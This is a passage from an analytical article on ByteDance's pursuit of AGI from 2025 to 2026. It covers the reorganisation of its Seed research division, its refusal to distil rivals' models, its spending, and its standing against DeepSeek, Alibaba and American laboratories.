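DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been much plainer about pursuing AGI. "Our goal is still to go for AGI," he told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story reprinted by Fidelity, quotes the interview. According to DW, he also said in it that DeepSeek did not care about the price war its model had started, because it was concentrating on AGI.

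He names the goal but doesn't define it or set a date for it in either article. Both articles take their definition from OpenAI. DeepSeek's AGI goal is only somewhat easier for outsiders to check than ByteDance's upper limit.

The larger difference is that DeepSeek, according to Reuters, deliberately avoided building apps and put its researchers and resources into a model that could match or beat OpenAI's, hoping other companies would build products on its work. An AGI goal is more believable from a company that has turned down other ways of making money. ByteDance was not going to close Doubao, its dozens of other products or the division whose job was to make more of them, but it could let Seed work more like DeepSeek and leave the products to Flow.

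The two goals sound so different perhaps because DeepSeek's researchers had no popular assistant whose daily users might distract them. Their founder could simply state the ultimate goal, while Liang Rubo first had to tell people what to stop pursuing.

### Safety in the reports

Neither Lv nor Pandaily reports that Liang said anything about safety, risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). The January articles on Seed Edge by Lv and TechNode do not mention these subjects either. All four are brief news items, so the omission does not show that Liang or the researchers ignored these subjects.

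In its launch post, which is a fuller source, ByteDance uses the word "alignment" once, for the stage of training that follows pre-training, and its interest there is in finding a more efficient way to train. ByteDance also proposes research on explainability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Such research can help people detect dangerous behaviour, but ByteDance's stated purpose is to understand where a model's ability to learn comes from and then improve it.

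Zhipu's published plan differs in this respect. The Standard lists "ultimate security governance" as part of the plan, meaning constraints on a model that tighten as it becomes more capable. The comparison is a little unfair to ByteDance's chief executive, since a company is more likely to include such an item in a published plan than a reporter is in a few paragraphs about a staff meeting.

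## Did ByteDance act on the goal, and what did it mean for China's AI race?

About a week after the all-hands, employees told the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead basic research at Seed. Wu had spent about 17 years at Google, working on search ranking, machine translation and the Gemini models, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a history of Seed from December 2026. He reported directly to Liang, not to Zhu Wenjia, who ran Seed at the time. Several team leaders moved from Zhu to Wu, including Xiang Liang, who had led the development of Doubao's language model. Zhu stayed to work on applications. He had built his career in recommendation algorithms and once run ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, so basic research passed from a manager with a product background to a career researcher.

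Wu talked to more than 100 of Seed's core researchers and found that the people were good but their groups cooperated poorly. ByteDance had long let teams try competing approaches side by side, which keeps options open. But a large model needs data, algorithms and computing systems from different teams, and a fault in any of them can delay the whole training run. Wu divided the research into long-term exploration (Edge), the next generation of models (Focus) and the current one (Base), and had teams share data and code. Some teams that had met every three months began reporting monthly. In October 2025, Zhu started reporting to Wu as well.

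This did not end the slowness. In the second half of 2025 the new Doubao model became unstable as it grew, and several teams spent about three months fixing it, just in time for a launch before the Lunar New Year. 雷峰网 also cites Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, who recalled that colleagues proposed some technical solutions, debated and tested them for months, and then chose the original proposal. Liang had complained of a similarly slow response in February 2025.

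ByteDance also spent more on people. *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (Lv, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company raised its annual bonus pool, including performance-based stock options, by 35% and increased spending on salary adjustments by 150%. The increases covered staff worldwide, so they are weak evidence of a commitment to better models. Seed's separate stock scheme, the "Doubao shares" that 邓 and 张 mention, is better evidence. Even so, a news summary on the technology site DoNews reports that more than 70 people left Seed in the year to April 2026, and that 30 of them took AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent.

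### The assistant as the "peak"

At the first all-hands of 2026, on 29 January, Liang made "Scaling New Heights" the keyword for the year and named the Doubao/Dola assistant as the goal. This looks like a reversal, because a year earlier he had told staff not to chase the daily users of any specific product.

The fuller account in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026) makes it less of one. Liang said that "most importantly" the company's models had to reach the forefront of the industry. He also argued that ByteDance had to do well both in consumer assistants and in selling model access to businesses, because only then would its models become more comprehensive and push the boundaries of intelligence. In this argument, products help improve the models, since developers learn from customers' requests where a model fails.

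ByteDance's trouble with coding supports his view. Cheng (2026) reports in *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* that business teams avoided Seed's coding model because of its limitations. Even Trae, the company's own coding tool, at first also used DeepSeek and Claude Code, so Seed learned little from real use. In 2026 ByteDance began requiring several application departments to use Seed's models.

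User targets are a stricter test of whether ByteDance acted on the goal. The company followed Liang's 2025 rule against chasing them with Doubao, where growth had become a burden, but not with Dola, its much smaller overseas app. Liang's reported remarks in January include no user targets, but Cheng reports that Dola had a target of 30 million daily users by the end of 2026, up from just over ten million a year earlier. Doubao had passed 200 million daily users after the Lunar New Year. Its budget for attracting new users was low, and ByteDance was introducing paid plans partly to slow growth, because so many users cost a great deal to serve.

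### The refusal to distil

By the summer of 2026 Seed's language models were behind, and distillation was a quick way to catch up. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same text. This costs far less than discovering how to make a model that good. American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their proprietary models.

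Zhang Yiming ruled out "using others' output to achieve short-term leaderboard rankings" and told Seed's researchers that AI development requires patience, according to a Reuters summary of a report in The Paper. 每日经济新闻's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！* (2026) adds that he would hold to this even if Seed's models temporarily fell behind those of its main Chinese competitors.

Liang repeated this position at the mid-year all-hands on 6 August. He said that leading overseas language models had pulled further ahead in the first half of the year, and that ByteDance would accept a temporary lag and keep developing its own models. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) gives a similar account, citing people familiar with the meeting.

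Zhu Wenjia gave the technical reasons on 3 December, at a ceremony for ByteDance's research scholarships. He conceded that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But he said that AGI was still in its early stages, and that a company that took shortcuts now might find it hard to get near the upper limit of intelligence.

His main objection, in the text that 王 reproduces, is that distillation hides the feedback researchers need. A team might test two pre-training recipes and find that one is slightly better. If the team then trains both models on several trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers, both may improve so much that the difference disappears, and the team no longer knows which recipe to use for a larger model. Zhu also expects distillation to become less useful, because models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable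 text, which leaves less to copy.

The objection about feedback is a good one, but a developer could partly avoid the problem by keeping some models free of distilled data for research and using that data only in the models it releases. That would take extra computing power, which ByteDance is short of. Zhu's explanation doesn't cover this option.

The motive is also disputed. The Information, an American technology publication, attributed the policy to US pressure over TikTok. Liang told the all-hands that a report of outside pressure, which he had seen the day before, was guesswork. He said the real reason was that the company wanted its team to delay gratification and build a sound technical foundation, which was critical to achieving AGI in the long term.

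His denial is weak evidence by itself, because he would have had reason to make it in either case. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or trade blacklisting, and a company with a large American business has more to lose from that than a start-up in Beijing. But Zhu's reasons would hold even if Washington had never mentioned distillation. Seed had also debated using it as competition increased, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*, so the answer was not obvious inside the company. ByteDance probably had both motives. Both lead to the same policy, so an outsider can't tell their effects apart until one of them goes away.

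The policy may also be less strict than it sounds. IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports that Zhang said in November that ByteDance should not rely on distillation *too much*. Cheng reports that the company had studied sample training data from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Even if ByteDance did not train on those samples, studying them would mean it was not ignoring rivals' output.

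### Models or products first?

The spending figures are enormous, but they are limited evidence that ByteDance acted on the goal, because chips that train a model can also be used to answer users' questions. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance's managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion for the year and $100 billion for 2027, figures that 邓 and 张 repeat. The larger sum is four times the 2025 level, which implies about $25 billion that year. Doubao has so many users that ByteDance would need to buy a lot of chips even if it cared only about the app. 钛媒体 cites an estimate by LatePost that in May 2026 Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run and brought in less than one million.

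The rapid growth of ByteDance's AI products supports the argument that products came first. Doubao grew from 78.6 million monthly users in January 2025 to 419 million in September 2026, by QuestMobile's count. By the end of July, ByteDance's AI model business was earning revenue at a rate of $4 billion a year. An office version of Doubao, launched in August, passed eight million daily users within three months, and the main app added shopping in time for the November sales. In August Liang said he hoped Doubao would become a "trunk" business of the company.

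Meanwhile, ByteDance released its language model Doubao 2.1 in June and planned version 2.2 for August, but 2.2 had not appeared by early December. In the same months, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu and another start-up, MiniMax, also released new models. The delay may have been a failure, but the reorganisation of August 2026 suggests that it was at least partly due to patience. Seed had kept separate data and post-training teams for text, code and images, and it now regrouped them into four departments: pre-training data, reinforcement learning, post-training for work and post-training for chat. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) connects the change with plans for a much larger model. The Financial Times put the possible size at ten trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts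 as it learns.

The delay hurt ByteDance's prestige, but there is no sign that Doubao lost many users. In October and November the office version began to offer models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, so the product team did not have to wait for Seed. That made it easier to be patient, but it also weakened the feedback from real use that ByteDance had been trying to improve by making its departments use Seed's models.

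Video is the clearest case of ByteDance putting the model first and gaining by it. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a researcher who had joined as a new graduate in 2021, wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues preferred 100 billion, because the larger run would cost more and might fail. Wu backed her, and Seedance 2.0 drew wide attention when it came out in February 2026. By July its successor could generate 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

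Seedance now earns far more from outside developers than ByteDance's own creative apps bring in, 钛媒体 reports. Seedance benefited from ByteDance's exceptional supply of training video, an advantage the company does not have in language. The creative apps include Jimeng, the leadership's favourite in 2024. ByteDance has since moved Jimeng's algorithm team into Seed, under Zeng.

Seed also set up a separate safety and alignment department in October 2026, the first at a large Chinese AI laboratory, according to IT之家. Seed, a division of roughly 1,000 people, hired about ten core researchers for the department.

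### ByteDance's place in late 2026

ByteDance's position in the AI race depends heavily on the kind of AI. IT之家 reports that Seed had no language model among the leaders on the main international rankings. Zhu pointed out that ByteDance had open-sourced its Seed-OSS models in 2025, so IT之家 is wrong that Seed had not released model weights to developers. The most useful recent figure for Alibaba is from the research firm IDC, in a headline beside 第一财经's article *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026).

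| Field | Standing in 2026 | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Further behind the overseas leaders than before | Liang, August |
| Coding models | Less noticed than Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Cheng |
| World models, which simulate physical or digital environments | About 10% behind the best in early 2026 | A Seed employee, via Cheng |
| Video generation | At the frontier | Liang, August |
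| AI apps in China | Doubao first by monthly users | QuestMobile, via 钛媒体 |
| Selling access to language models in China | Alibaba's cloud division first, with 46.6% | IDC, via 第一财经 |

Two of these judgements come from ByteDance's own chief executive. His admission about language models is more credible than his praise for the video model, though Bloomberg also treats video as the company's clear strength.

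The best-known outside estimate is that ByteDance is six months behind the frontier. It goes back to an interview that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave to Bloomberg's Emily Chang at Davos on 20 January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he said Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier", and singled out ByteDance as the most capable. He added that the companies had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier, and that DeepSeek had relied partly on the outputs of Western models. A week later, Caixin Global's commentary *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026) applied the six-month figure to ByteDance in particular. Shortly before Davos, Hassabis had also told CNBC of a gap of months, but he named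 Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

Ten months later Zhang was much gloomier. He told an all-hands for ByteDance's AI teams that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not draw level before 2029 or 2030. The two estimates measure different things. Hassabis was estimating how far behind the Chinese companies were, and Zhang how long it would take to catch leaders who keep moving. If ByteDance is *g* years behind and progresses *r* times as fast as the leaders, it draws level after

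*g* / (*r* − 1) years.

To close a half-year gap in three years, Seed would have to progress about 17% faster than OpenAI and Anthropic (*r* ≈ 1.17). To close a full-year gap, it would have to progress 33% faster. But if the gap widened in the first half of 2026, as Liang said, Seed was progressing more slowly than they were (*r* < 1). Hassabis's figure was therefore probably out of date by August, and Zhang's date assumes that Seed will speed up considerably. In *小K快评：张一鸣的“差距说”，到底差在哪里？*, 田 (2026) interprets Zhang's remark as an attempt to steady morale while lowering short-term expectations, which seems right.

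Zhang considered pre-training data the most pressing problem. According to Bloomberg, he said Seed's dataset was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its top American rivals, which can hardly be right. Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading laboratories train on nearly 200 trillion tokens. A dataset even two orders of magnitude smaller would have about two trillion, no more than the "several trillion" Zhu imagined a team adding in distilled data alone. Zhu said the American datasets were several times the size of Chinese ones, which is more believable and still a serious handicap. AI models may have written at least half of the 200 trillion tokens, and Zhu estimated that a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion to get 100 trillion good ones.

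That takes chips, which ByteDance has trouble getting. 钛媒体 reports that it has limited access to advanced foreign chips, that Huawei cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand, and that ByteDance's own chip performed below expectations this year. ByteDance did pre-train Seed-OSS on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*, and intends to train larger models on them.

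Every Chinese developer has some version of this problem. Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of overtaking American ones, because they spent their computing power on delivering products while the Americans explored new directions. If he is right, Doubao's popularity has a drawback for Seed, because serving users takes computing power that could go to research.

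### What the speech can have changed

Much of what ByteDance did after the February 2025 speech had begun before it. Zhang started meeting AI researchers frequently in the last quarter of 2023, and in 2024 the company began offering outstanding new PhDs at least a million yuan a year. Seed Edge was also under way by the time of the speech. ByteDance had probably decided to hire Wu by then too, since few people leave a senior post at Google after 17 years on a few weeks' notice.

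The technical work that Zhu was proudest of in December 2026 also came before the speech. Seed built its large-scale training system, MegaScale, in 2023. In 2024 it released VeRL, now a common tool for reinforcement learning, and proposed Hyper-Connections, which widen the path along which information travels through a model. DeepSeek later developed that idea and used it in its V4 model. When Liang asked for more experiments, Seed's researchers were already producing ideas that rivals would adopt.

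DeepSeek's success explains much of the rest. ByteDance's main AI product had just lost its lead, so the company would have reviewed its priorities whatever Liang said at the all-hands. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba also improved their models, and there is no sign that any of them did so because of Liang's speech. They did have to compete with ByteDance's spending and hiring, and with Doubao's user base.

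The speech is more likely to have mattered after the DeepSeek emergency had passed. By September 2025 Doubao had 172 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 145 million, and ByteDance could have gone back to judging its AI work by user numbers. But in August 2026, according to DoNews's summary, Zhang was still putting the upper limit of intelligence ahead of a short-term lead, which by then meant letting competitors release better language models first. The priority Liang had set in February 2025 was a reason for that choice, and DeepSeek's app no longer was, although Zhang may well have held that priority before Liang announced it.
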